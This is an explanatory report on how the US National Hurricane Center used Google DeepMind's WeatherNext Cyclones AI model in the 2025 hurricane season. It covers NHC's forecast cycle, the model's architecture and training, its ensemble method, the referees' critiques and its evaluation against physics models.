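# The US National Hurricane Center's use of Google DeepMind's cyclone model in the 2025 hurricane season

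## How the National Hurricane Center makes a forecast

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI weather models in live forecasting for the first time. These models predict the weather from patterns in past data, without solving the equations of the atmosphere. One of them, a cyclone model that Google DeepMind and Google Research developed in partnership with NHC, predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms up to three days ahead slightly more accurately than NHC's own forecasters. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models and combinations of models with NHC's official forecasts, and only the Google model was more accurate than those forecasts over that range.

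The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is part of the US National Weather Service and is based on the campus of Florida International University in Miami. Its hurricane specialists watch continuously for tropical cyclones, rotating storms that draw their energy from warm ocean water. They cover the North Atlantic, including the Caribbean and the Gulf, and the eastern North Pacific as far west as 140° W, where a centre in Honolulu takes over. NHC issues coastal watches and warnings for the United States and its Caribbean territories. It only makes recommendations to other countries in the region, through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. Other units in the same building estimate storms' positions and strength from satellite images, forecast the rise of the sea at the coast, and arrange flights into storms.

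### What a forecast contains

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast for each active storm every six hours. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. The line of positions is the track. The maximum wind, or intensity, is the highest one-minute average wind speed anywhere in the storm at a height of 10 metres. In the *Glossary of NHC Terms*, a cyclone becomes a tropical storm at 34 knots (63 km/h) and a hurricane at 64 knots (119 km/h).

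The forecaster also predicts the storm's size by estimating how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the centre in each quarter of the compass. NHC forecasts these distances, called "wind radii", for all five days at 34 and 50 knots, and for three days at 64 knots, which is hurricane force.

The center publishes each forecast as a set of texts, which it explains in *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*. The public advisory tells general readers the storm's current state, the warnings in force and the expected hazards. The forecast/advisory gives the numbers in a fixed format for computers. A table of probabilities shows the chance of strong winds at particular towns and offshore sites. In the discussion, the forecaster explains the reasoning behind the forecast, usually including what the models showed and often how much confidence to place in it. The discussions are the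 best contemporary record of how forecasters used a new model.

The best-known product is the forecast cone. The National Hurricane Center (2026) draws it by placing a circle around each forecast position and enclosing all the circles. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast's errors over the previous five years. In 2025 the Atlantic circle had a radius of 39 nautical miles for the one-day forecast and 213 nautical miles for the five-day forecast. The circles depend only on past errors, so the cone doesn't widen when a storm is harder to predict.

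NHC uses its forecasts to issue watches and warnings that prompt people to act. A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means that NHC expects them. NHC issues a watch 48 hours before it expects 34-knot winds to arrive and a warning 36 hours before, because preparing becomes difficult once those winds begin. The decision therefore depends on the storm's forecast position, size and strength about two days ahead. Forecasters also allow for error, so they put more coastline under warning when the forecast is less certain.

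### Three hours from observation to advisory

A forecast cycle starts at 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 UTC, when weather services worldwide take their main observations. In summer, the 1200 UTC cycle starts at 8 a.m. in Miami, and its advisory is due three hours later, at 1500 UTC. The timetable below comes from WMO's *Advisory Preparation Exercise* (2023), which trains forecasters from the region by taking them through an NHC cycle for a realistic tropical storm in the north-western Caribbean.

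The forecaster first decides where the storm is and how strong it is. Satellite images, satellite measurements of wind at the sea surface and, if a flight is under way, aircraft readings all arrive during the first half hour. By 1230 two groups of analysts have also sent estimates based on the pattern of the clouds. In the exercise, the aircraft's position for the centre was about 33 nautical miles from the average of the two satellite estimates. NHC's forecaster chose a point between them and noted that the uncertainty was higher than usual. The wind estimates ranged from 35 to 40 knots. The forecaster must also choose a direction and speed of motion. The storm had moved slightly east of north at 4 knots over the past 6 hours, but north-west at 7 knots over the past 24. NHC usually prefers the longer period, which smooths out wobbles, unless the storm is truly turning.

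At 1245 the forecaster submits these starting values to a supercomputer. The simplest models return a forecast within minutes, and by 1300 the forecaster has the full set of model output, called guidance. The guidance does not include the newest runs of the large models. The 1200 run of the main American model, for example, is not ready until about 1600, an hour after the advisory goes out, so forecasters use the 0600 run, which software adjusts to match the storm's observed position and strength at 1200.

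Forecasters spend the next hour on the forecast itself, starting with the track, then the intensity, then the wind radii. Those taking the exercise first look at how the guidance has shifted over the past 18 hours and where the last official forecast placed the storm. Then they choose a position for each lead time (the number of hours ahead). The previous forecast matters because people have already made plans around it. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, over 2023–25, official Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the leading models did.

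Forecasting intensity takes more judgment. In the exercise, guidance for three days ahead ranged from 40 knots, a modest tropical storm, to 80 knots, a hurricane. Two methods of combining the models gave 57 and 61 knots, and the previous official forecast, updated for the new starting point, gave 68. The forecaster has no rule for choosing among these values. New aircraft data arrived 94 minutes into the cycle, showing a surface wind of 53 knots, well above every earlier estimate. The forecaster had to decide whether to start again with about half an hour left before other offices joined the call.

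That call takes place at 1400. NHC, local National Weather Service offices and the Department of Defense agree on US watches and warnings and on the wording for storm surge, rain and tornadoes. Forecasters must also contact the weather services of any other countries in the storm's path. They then have about 30 to 45 minutes left to write. The advisory goes out at 1500, media briefings start at 1515, and the next cycle begins at 1800.

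After a storm ends, NHC reviews all the data, including data that arrived too late for the forecaster, and reconstructs the storm's position, intensity and size at six-hour intervals. NHC scores every forecast against this reconstruction, called the best track, which is deliberately smoothed. Cangialosi and colleagues note that even when a forecaster knows exactly where a hurricane with a clear eye is at 1200 UTC, its best-track position may be 5 to 10 miles away because the eye was wobbling at that moment. Small differences between models at short lead times therefore deserve some caution.

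### The guidance

The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists more than forty models and combinations of models. They differ in how they work, how long they take to run and what they predict well.

Global physics models cover the whole planet and are strongest at forecasting a storm's track. Each starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere (the initial conditions) and solves the equations of motion forward in small time steps on a three-dimensional grid. The two most relevant to this report are the American GFS, with grid points about 13 km apart, and the IFS of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with grid points about 9 km apart.

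Weather centres also run such models many times from the same starting time, with slight differences in the initial conditions or in the model itself. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The American ensemble has 31 members and the European one has 50. The outcome is fairly predictable only when the members stay close together. Forecasters also use the average of the members as a forecast.

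Regional hurricane models solve similar equations over a smaller area, which leaves computing power for finer detail. The current American one, HAFS, has two versions. It uses a fine grid around the storm, with points about 2 km apart, inside a coarser grid. NHC forecasters request a run when they have a storm to follow. Among physics models, regional models are the main ones used to forecast intensity.

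Statistical models need far less computing power than physics models. The simplest, CLIPER5, predicts a storm's track from the date and the storm's position, strength and recent motion, based on how past storms behaved. It uses no data on the current atmosphere, so its forecasts are poor, but NHC uses them as a baseline and measures the skill of other track forecasts by how much they improve on it. *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) describes the simple models that NHC maintains for forecasting and as baselines. More capable statistical models such as SHIPS and LGEM, which forecast intensity, apply formulas fitted to past storms to data on the surrounding winds and the state of the ocean. They take the atmospheric data from a global physics model.

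A consensus combines forecasts from different models, whereas an ensemble usually runs one model repeatedly. The simplest consensus is a plain average, such as TVCA for Atlantic tracks. HCCA instead weights its members by their past performance and tries to correct their known biases. Averaging helps to the extent that the members err in different ways. If two models have unrelated errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is about 30% smaller. If their errors are always identical, averaging gains nothing. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the Atlantic over 2023–25, the best consensus aids matched the official track forecasts, while the IFS, the best single model in the comparison, trailed both by about 5% in skill at most lead times.

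AI weather models are the newest kind of guidance. Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science operations officer, describes them in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Like a physics model, an AI model starts from the present state of the atmosphere. It then applies relationships between pressure, wind, temperature and so on that it has learned from decades of past weather, and it needs much less computing to do so. The 2025 set included the Google DeepMind model and AI systems from ECMWF and from the US weather service's own modelling centre. (Neural networks as such were not new to NHC, which already had one for combining intensity forecasts.)

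Hogsett values the new models partly for their accuracy and partly for their variety. They work differently from physics models and so make different errors, which gives forecasters a better idea of the range of possible outcomes. Because different errors partly cancel in an average, an AI model would be worth including in a consensus even if it were no better than the others. But the AI models are not fully independent of physics models. Most were trained on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by fitting a physics model to old observations, and they also take their initial conditions from the centres that run physics models. If the starting analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both kinds of model will start with that error.

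### Why track and intensity needed different models

Air currents thousands of kilometres across mostly steer a tropical cyclone, so forecasting its track requires a good forecast of high- and low-pressure systems over a large part of the hemisphere. Its intensity depends far more on conditions near the core, where warm, moist air rises in a ring of thunderstorms around the eye. The ring can be only a few tens of kilometres across. *WeatherNext* (2026), by Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that coarser global models did best on track and high-resolution local models did best on intensity, and that a global grid fine enough for both forecasts would have taken too much computing power.

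In NHC's figures for 2023–25, the IFS was the best individual model for Atlantic tracks but had little or no skill on intensity. Its intensity forecasts were hardly better than those of a formula that uses only the recent behaviour of the storm and the behaviour of past storms. Two regional models from the generation before HAFS were the best individual models for intensity at most lead times, but they trailed the IFS on track.

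The hardest cases to forecast involve rapid intensification, which NHC defines as a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. A 50-knot tropical storm can become an 80-knot hurricane within a day, which is less than the 36 hours' notice that a hurricane warning is supposed to give.

AI weather models at first shared the global models' weakness on intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes remarkable progress on tracks but a persistent tendency to make storms too weak. Coarse grids are a likely cause, since most of the AI models on NHC's list have points 28 km apart, too far to capture a narrow ring of wind. But experiments in ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* suggest that training matters too. ECMWF's researchers trained one model in the same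 way as the centre's operational AI system, with a final stage of training on chains of successive forecast steps. It improved on tracks but fell well behind the IFS on intensity. When they left out the final stage, the model kept most of its accuracy on tracks, roughly matched the IFS on intensity and did better beyond 36 hours. A likely reason is that training on long chains penalises a model less for blurring a storm than for putting a sharp one in the wrong place. Still, the IFS has a poor record on intensity at NHC, so matching it does not make a model good at forecasting intensity.

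Google DeepMind's cyclone model works on a 28 km grid, about fifteen times coarser than the fine grid of HAFS. Its developers aimed to make it predict track and intensity together.

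## How Google DeepMind's model predicts a cyclone

Google DeepMind published its cyclone model under the name WeatherNext Cyclones. The model forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, up to 15 days ahead. At each step it also predicts where tropical cyclones are, how strong they are and how far their winds reach.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the model that ran live in 2025. Four of its authors work at NHC, including Cangialosi and Martinez, who also wrote the centre's verification report. *Nature* published the paper with the referees' objections and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. An earlier paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), describes the same kind of network without the cyclone outputs.

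### One forecast, six hours at a time

A forecast starts from two states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, so that the input shows how the weather is changing. Each state is a stack of maps, each with just over a million points spaced 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Temperature, humidity, the three components of the wind and the height of the pressure surface each have 13 maps, for levels from near the ground to about 20 km up. Five more maps cover surface conditions: air temperature, two components of the wind, pressure and sea temperature. The network also receives fixed maps of terrain and coastlines, and the time of day and year.

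The network first gathers these values onto a mesh of 40,962 points, spaced almost evenly over the globe and roughly 120 km apart. It then processes them in 24 layers. In each layer, every mesh point combines its own values with those of points up to 32 links away, or nearly 4,000 km, which is far enough to include the pressure systems that steer a storm. The network then transfers the results back to the 28 km grid. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, which documents an independent adaptation of the released model, lists these dimensions and gives a total of about 184 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

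The network outputs the state of the atmosphere six hours later, plus maps of rainfall and cyclone properties. For the next step, the program replaces the older of the two starting states with the new one and runs the network again. The program does not feed the rainfall and cyclone maps back in. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast, which takes about a minute on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

### What the network learned from

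The developers trained the network in six stages. They began with ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF, using data from 1979 to 2017 and the first days of 2018. Most of this training used a one-degree grid, which has a sixteenth as many points as the full 0.25-degree grid. The developers ran 400,000 rounds of adjustment on this smaller grid with 12-hour steps, then 100,000 with 6-hour steps. They ran another 32,000 rounds on the full grid.

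The developers then added cyclones to the training. They adjusted only the part of the network that produces the cyclone maps for 5,000 rounds, then trained the whole network on weather and cyclones together for another 20,000. For the last 18,000 rounds, they replaced ERA5 with the analyses that ECMWF has produced for its daily forecasts since 2016.

That switch prepared the network for live use, because ERA5 isn't available in time for a forecast. ERA5 fits a 2016 version of ECMWF's physics model to observations from 12-hour windows. The operational analyses instead use the version current at the time, and only observations that were made within three hours of the analysis time and arrived soon enough. In the last stage, the network also trained on its own output, with each prediction fed back in to make the next, for up to eight steps, or 48 hours.

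The storm data came from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks. Some weather agencies average a storm's maximum wind over ten minutes instead of one, so the developers relied on the records of NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center. They also converted wind estimates from Chinese, Indian, Australian and Réunion agencies to the American scale and made an extra training target from them.

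One referee asked whether patterns the model learned from the North Atlantic, where records are good, might bias its predictions in the Indian Ocean. The authors accepted that this could happen, but replied that the model had improved on earlier models in every ocean basin in 2023 and 2024.

IBTrACS has records of nearly 5,000 storms, which is very few for training a network of this size. Google DeepMind says the weather data totals nearly 20 terabytes. Training on both together should let the network learn how the atmosphere behaves from the plentiful weather maps, and use the storm records only to learn how a cyclone's strength and size relate to those maps. For each season, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so the 2025 version used no data from after 2024.

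### Turning a storm into maps and back

A best track is a short table of times, positions, winds, pressures and wind radii. The network produces maps, so the developers had to convert between the two formats.

One map shows where storms exist. Its value is 1 at a storm's centre, falls smoothly to zero in a patch around it and is zero everywhere else. Because the patch is smooth, the error is small if the network places the storm slightly off, and it grows with the distance. The developers set the radius of the patches at 120 km. This covers several grid points but keeps the patches from overlapping, since no two storms in the record came within 240 km of each other. They didn't test other values, because each test would have required retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation.

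The remaining cyclone maps give the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the radius at which its wind peaks, and its wind radii. Each value assumes that the storm's centre is at that grid point, so the wind map shows how strong the storm would be if it were centred there. The developers left the training maps blank away from storms and ignored the blank areas in scoring, so predicting "no storm" across the empty ocean did not improve the network's score. They also gave the existence, wind and pressure maps ten times the standard weight, because storms cover so little of the globe.

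A separate program, the tracker, turns the predicted maps back into a path. In live use, it starts from the agencies' real-time estimate of the storm's position. After each six-hour step, it searches the existence map near the storm's last position, finds the patch and estimates its centre more finely than the 28 km grid. It then reads the storm's wind, pressure and radii from the other maps. It discards candidates with an existence value below 0.3, a threshold the developers told a referee they had chosen by rule of thumb. The tracker can also start a new path when a patch appears where no storm yet exists.

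To measure what the cyclone maps contribute, the developers ran a conventional tracker on the weather maps alone for storms from 2023. The tracker located cyclones by signs such as a pressure minimum and estimated the maximum wind from the central pressure. Its paths were almost as accurate as those made with the cyclone maps, with a small but significant loss at short lead times, when rounding to the nearest grid point matters most. Its intensity forecasts were consistently worse. So the model's skill on track comes mostly from its global weather forecast, but its skill on intensity depends on the cyclone maps.

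### The tracker change of 25 September 2025

Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts on its Weather Lab website on 12 June 2025. For the first fifteen weeks, it used an earlier version of the tracker. That version was flawed because it calculated a storm's properties by averaging over the whole patch around the centre, giving more weight to points with a higher existence value.

Each point on a property map describes a storm centred at that point, so when the tracker averaged points, it mixed the correct values with values for storms centred tens of kilometres away. This smoothed out the properties that depend on the exact position of the centre, especially the wind radii. The early version also had no step for removing stray candidates, so a path could jump from one place to another.

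The new tracker first locates the storm's centre and then uses only the four grid points around it, weighting each by its closeness (bilinear interpolation). If the centre lies midway between the northern and southern points, and a quarter of the way from the western pair to the eastern pair, each western point counts for 37.5% of the result and each eastern point for 12.5%. The tracker also removes unlikely candidates as it moves from step to step, which reduces the jumps.

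The network stayed the same. Alet, Andersson and colleagues ran both trackers on the 2025 storms and found that the new one gave noticeably better intensity and very much better wind radii, with similar paths. For most of the season, forecasters therefore received poorer estimates of storms' strength and size than the network could have supplied. Hurricane Melissa, in October, came after the change. Scores for the forecasts issued during the season mix results from the two trackers, while a rerun of the whole season with the new tracker measures the finished system rather than the forecasts available in August.

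### Why each run gives a different forecast

To make an ensemble, the model has to produce different forecasts from the same starting point. To vary them, the program draws 32 random numbers from a normal distribution at every six-hour step and feeds them to the network.

Each layer of the network repeatedly rescales the values passing through it to a standard range, then stretches and shifts them by amounts that the 32 numbers control. The parameters for one draw are θ = θ* + Δε, where θ* is the average network, ε is the noise and Δ is a learned table that converts the noise into changes to the parameters. Each draw therefore gives a slightly different network, which is mathematically a different function, so the developers call the method a functional generative network. ECMWF similarly varies the settings inside its physics model to make an ensemble.

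The same 32 numbers apply everywhere on the globe, so the 87 million output values can vary in only 32 independent ways at each step. A change in one place therefore tends to come with matching changes around it. If the developers had added separate noise at each grid point, neighbouring points would have varied independently and the maps would have come out speckled. Other groups have had to filter out such speckle or penalise it in training.

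Alet, Price and colleagues found the new model eight times faster over a 15-day forecast than GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous ensemble model, although the new model is larger and takes twice as many steps. At each step, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it in about 40 passes through its network, while the new model needs only one pass.

The researchers gave a referee another reason for preferring it. GenCast's method requires a noisy copy of the answer as an input during training. Cyclone maps are blank except around storms, so the pattern of blanks in that copy would reveal where the storm was going to be.

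### How training rewards the right amount of spread

During training the network makes two forecasts from the same starting states, each with its own noise. A formula called the fair continuous ranked probability score, or fair CRPS, grades them together. For N forecasts x₁ to x_N of a quantity whose true value is y, it is:

fair CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A lower score is better. The part before the minus sign is the average error of the forecasts, and the part after it is a credit for the differences between them. With two forecasts the formula reduces to:

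½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

If a storm's maximum wind turns out to be 100 knots, forecasts of 90 and 110 are each wrong by 10 and differ by 20. Their score is the average error minus half the difference, or 10 − 10 = 0. Forecasts of 80 and 90 are wrong by 15 on average and differ by 10, so they score 15 − 5 = 10. With two forecasts, the score is how far the true value lies outside the range between them.

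The network does best when its forecasts vary exactly as much as the real outcomes. Spreading them more widely doesn't help, because the two draws of noise are independent and so can't be relied on to produce one high forecast and one low one. If storms end up at 90 knots half the time and at 110 knots the other half, a network that always predicts the average, 100, scores 10 (lower is better). A network that predicts 90 or 110 at random scores 5 on average, because it scores 20 when both forecasts pick the wrong value, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. A network that predicts 60 or 140 at random scores 20 on average.

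A model trained to make a single best guess would score well by predicting 100 knots in this example, even though the storm never has that strength. The same averaging blurs storms on a map. A network that makes several forecasts can instead put a sharp storm in a different place in each. This may be why training on chains of steps doesn't seem to have weakened storms here, as it did in ECMWF's experiments. Alet, Price and colleagues found that the chains improved their forecasts and made rare breakdowns at long lead times less likely, but they did not isolate the effect on storm intensity.

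The formula needs at least two forecasts. The model's developers told a referee that using more than two would make each adjustment less noisy, but with the same amount of computing, the network would train on fewer dates at a time.

Another referee noticed a gap in this scheme. The developers calculate the score separately for every grid point and variable, then take a weighted average. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of two towns 300 km apart, and each is equally likely to be hit. A model could give each town the correct 50% chance and still produce forecasts in which the storm hits both towns, or neither, without getting a worse score.

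In practice, the model's forecasts for different places fit together well. Alet, Price and colleagues scored averages over whole regions, which are sensitive to errors in how places are related. The network did 8.7% better than GenCast, even though GenCast's training takes those relationships into account. They speculate that, with only 32 numbers to vary, the easiest way for the network to get every point right is to model how the points are related. In their replies about the *Nature* paper, they called the result surprising and left a full investigation to others. The forecasts do have small flaws. Some maps of humidity at high altitude show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh, possibly because the 32 numbers tie neighbouring points together too tightly.

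### Fifty forecasts, then a thousand

Noise represents what the network can't determine from the starting maps, such as the effect of weather systems too small for the grid. It doesn't account for faults in the network itself, so the developers trained four networks from different random starting parameters and combined their forecasts. Each network took about four days to train and used 560 chip-days of computing. The developers informally tried more than four networks and saw no significant gain.

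While developing the weather-only version, Alet, Price and colleagues checked the output for 2022 and found that one of the four networks was producing unstable forecasts. They replaced it with a network trained from a new random start.

In 2025 each of the four networks made 16 forecasts, and all 64 ran at once on separate chips. The developers kept 50 to match the size of the ensembles from global physics models, taking 13 from each of two networks and 12 from each of the other two. The single summary forecast is the average of the members that still contain the storm, provided that at least 30% do, so members in which the storm has died out don't lower the average intensity.

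For the 2026 season, Google DeepMind raised the number of forecasts to 1,000. Each network makes another 240, for a total of 1,024, and the developers again discard the extra 24. Making and saving the forecasts takes about 20 minutes on 256 chips.

Running 1,000 forecasts instead of 50 makes it easier to assess unlikely but dangerous outcomes. The smallest chance above zero that an ensemble of 50 can show is 2%, compared with 0.1% for an ensemble of 1,000. This matters to people whose precautions cost very little compared with the damage they prevent. In tests on past storms, 1,000 forecasts looking seven days ahead were worth more than 50 looking five days ahead to users whose precautions cost a thousandth of the possible loss.

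### What the referees questioned

The first draft presented the model as a shift in how forecasting is done, which one referee thought overstated. The referee's main objection was that the predicted weather affects the predicted cyclone but not the reverse. If the cyclone maps show a 140-knot storm, the weather maps for the same moment contain a broader, weaker version, and only that version carries over into the next step. The referee therefore saw the model as a global weather forecast with a cyclone-reading tool attached, and asked why the two needed to be trained together.

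The authors agreed that the cyclone outputs have no effect on the weather forecast, but maintained that joint training was critical because storm records are so scarce. Their evidence for this is mixed. Training on storms improved the storm paths visible in the weather maps, but only at lead times of five to seven days, and they call the gain marginal. The cyclone maps clearly improved intensity forecasts, but the authors compared them with a conventional tracker, not with the alternative the referee had in mind, a separate network trained to read a storm's strength from finished weather maps.

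Because the influence is one-way, the model also doesn't calculate a storm's strength at one step from its strength at the step before. The referee worried that the values might jump between steps. The authors replied that the weather maps change smoothly, and that jumps would have caused many false predictions of rapid intensification, which they did not see. They couldn't rule out small inconsistencies, but said that forecasters had not reported any.

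The network does not receive the storm's measured wind speed as an input. Google DeepMind left it out because real-time estimates differ from the revised best tracks used in training, and it was concerned that the mismatch would make the model less reliable. A forecast can therefore begin with a wind speed that differs from what an aircraft has just measured. NHC's adjusted version, GDMI, is partly meant to correct this.

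The referee also pointed out that the model can't start from raw observations. Satellites, balloons, ships and aircraft measure the atmosphere unevenly, so a weather centre has to combine their readings with a recent physics-model forecast to get a complete picture. WeatherNext Cyclones takes that picture from ECMWF, and the revised paper explicitly acknowledges this dependence. Ferran Alet, one of the lead developers, told Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist* that physics models are very good at describing the past and present, while AI is better at predicting the future. An agency that used only this model's forecasts would still need ECMWF, or a centre like it, to run a physics model every day.

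The model also treats ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere as exact. Every member of Google DeepMind's ensemble starts from the same state, whereas ECMWF varies the starting state of its own members to allow for errors in the observations. The paper's first draft suggested that the method covered this uncertainty, but a revision corrected the claim after the referee objected.

### Accurate intensity from a coarse grid

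WeatherNext Cyclones uses a 28 km grid, so the whole eye of a hurricane can fit between two grid points. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, it still predicted intensity more accurately on average than HAFS, a regional model with a 2 km grid.

Reading a hurricane's highest wind off a coarse grid underestimates the storm's strength. WeatherNext Cyclones avoids this because it learned to predict the wind speeds in the best tracks directly. Coarse maps still contain useful clues to a storm's strength. GenCast's intensity forecasts improved markedly when the developers estimated wind speeds from the storm's central pressure instead of reading them off the map. WeatherNext Cyclones may work similarly to statistical models such as SHIPS, but with far more information.

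But this doesn't explain how the model can outperform one that simulates the storm's core. Google DeepMind says that the result surprised scientists and that the reason remains an open research question. A smaller version of the model has grid points 111 km apart, so the entire core of a hurricane can fit between them. It was still mostly more accurate than earlier models, though less accurate than the full version. It is unclear how much of this difference between the two versions comes from the grid, because the smaller one also has fewer layers and uses one network instead of four.

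Google DeepMind released the code and the trained networks in August 2026 under licences that allow anyone to reuse and modify them, so outside researchers can now investigate the model themselves. One forecast with the full model needs roughly 50 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller version runs on a single chip in a free online notebook.

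## Testing the model and fitting it into the six-hour forecast cycle

### How the partnership began

In March 2025 Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson of Google DeepMind visited the National Hurricane Center in Miami and gave its experts a first look at the cyclone model. *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), a post on Google's company blog, describes the meeting. The audience included a leading hurricane specialist who had suggested in a paper some years earlier that track forecasts might have reached their limit. Andersson recalled that the specialist called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". The post does not name the specialist, and the account comes only from Google.

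Google's earlier weather models, including GraphCast and GenCast, had shown some promise in predicting storm tracks but did poorly on intensity, and forecasters did not fully trust them. NHC's Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the centre spent 2024 and 2025 learning how AI models behave and building trust in them.

In October 2020, Google and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, announced a three-year agreement (9to5Google, 2020). It covered the use of AI on NOAA's satellite and environmental data, and AI training for the agency's staff. The cyclone work came under a new agreement, which NOAA announced on 2 July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Google team up to tackle hurricanes with AI*. By then forecasters had been seeing the model's live output for about three weeks.

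The new agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a standard arrangement between US federal laboratories and companies. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but not money, so NOAA could not pay Google under it. NOAA announced the following division of work:

- Google supplies cyclone forecasts in near real time and runs Weather Lab, the website that displays them.
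- NOAA supplies data and the output of its own models, and routinely evaluates Google's new and updated models.
- Both share the results with the public and with other scientists.

NOAA did not announce how long the agreement lasts, what it costs either side or who owns the results. The text of the agreement does not appear to be public.

Kate Musgrave, a research scientist at Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), which does research with NOAA, led a team that evaluated the model. Mark DeMaria and James Franklin, also at CIRA, were the first and second authors on the 2022 paper about NHC's own guidance models. Franklin is also a former NHC branch chief, as Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports.

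NHC's forecasters also influenced what Google built. Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google Research, sat with one of them to review the Weather Lab display, which showed predictions for existing storms. The forecaster found it helpful but said much of the work concerns storms that have not formed yet. Google then added an "expert mode" for selected testers, which marks possible future storms with small circles. Each circle represents one of the ensemble's 50 forecasts, or a chance of about 2%.

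### Tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024

Before the season, Google's researchers tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 that were not in its training data. They retrained it for each season, as they did for live use, using only data an agency would have had at the time.

The forecasts were scored against NHC's best tracks under NHC's rules. A forecast counts only if the storm was tropical or subtropical at the time and every model in the comparison predicted that the storm would still exist. This keeps a model from gaining an advantage by skipping difficult cases that the others attempted.

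Google DeepMind published the main results in June 2025 in *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI*. For storms in the North Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km (76 nautical miles) closer to the storm's actual position than those of ENS, ECMWF's ensemble. The model's five-day forecasts were about as accurate as ENS's three-and-a-half-day forecasts. Google's researchers estimated that an improvement of that size had typically taken more than a decade.

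The model's average intensity error was smaller than that of HAFS, NOAA's regional hurricane model. For storm size, Google said only that the model's early results were comparable with those of physics models.

Both of the stronger claims came from Google's internal tests, but the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* paper gives enough detail to assess them. In one comparison, Alet and colleagues scored the model against two versions of HAFS and two older regional models. Its track forecasts were better than all four at every lead time, and its intensity forecasts were better at almost every lead time. The comparison used 718 one-day forecasts but only 216 five-day forecasts. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm share much of their error, so those 216 are far from independent.

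Another weakness of the intensity result is that it compares a single HAFS forecast with an average of 50 Google forecasts. Averaging would reduce the error even if each of the 50 were no better than a HAFS run. A *Nature* referee called the comparison unfair. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives the ensemble a systematic advantage, but argue that forecasters routinely use ensemble averages and that NHC scores them alongside single runs. That is a good answer for a forecaster choosing which forecast to trust, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the averaging.

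This objection doesn't apply to the 140 km figure, because ENS is also an ensemble. In the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues gave ENS an advantage by assuming that its forecasts reach forecasters in time for the next six-hour cycle. In practice they usually arrive too late, and forecasters have to use a run that is 12 hours old. The version of ENS tested was also up to date, because almost all the Atlantic and eastern Pacific test cases came after ECMWF halved its grid spacing in June 2023.

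The results for storm size improved between the two publications. In the *Nature* supplement, the model predicts wind radii better than all four regional models at every lead time. The September 2025 tracker upgrade probably explains much of the improvement.

CIRA's evaluation supported Google's. Musgrave's team found that the model had "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models for track and intensity", and Musgrave said they looked forward to confirming this with real-time forecasts. But CIRA was not fully independent, since Musgrave, Franklin and DeMaria later became co-authors of the *Nature* paper.

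Google also put more than two years of the model's past forecasts online for anyone to download and score. One of the referees for Alet and colleagues' *Nature* paper had separately evaluated the model's live forecasts, and reported in the published review that it gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models did.

A live season is harder than a test on past storms. In the tests, the tracker started from the revised best tracks instead of the real-time estimates it has to use when forecasting live. Live forecasts also had to arrive on time, which tests on past storms cannot measure.

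### Weather Lab and the word "experimental"

Google launched Weather Lab on 12 June 2025. The website showed live forecasts from the cyclone model and two of Google's general weather models, next to forecasts from ECMWF's physics models. Some discussions of the 2025 season call the cyclone model FNV3, and Hugging Face identifies it as the model later published as WeatherNext Cyclones.

Google DeepMind called the cyclone model experimental and Weather Lab a research tool. It warned users that the forecasts came from models still under development and directed them to their national weather service for official warnings. But anyone could now compare Google's forecast with NHC's. Two weeks after the launch, News4JAX's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) included a map of Tropical Storm Andrea that showed Google's predicted positions as blue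 dots just north of NHC's official track.

NHC forecasters could use the model even while it was labeled "experimental." Hogsett said that NHC and its partners tested the AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began to use the AI models alongside their other tools as guidance for the official forecast. Michigan Public reported that NHC mentioned the Google model in many of its forecast discussions, especially those for Hurricane Melissa.

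A forecaster could move the official track towards the Google model's track and cite the model as a reason. The label did not make the model's output an NHC forecast, and forecasters remained responsible for watches and warnings. Hogsett said NHC was ready to begin adding AI models to its regular tools only after the 2025 season.
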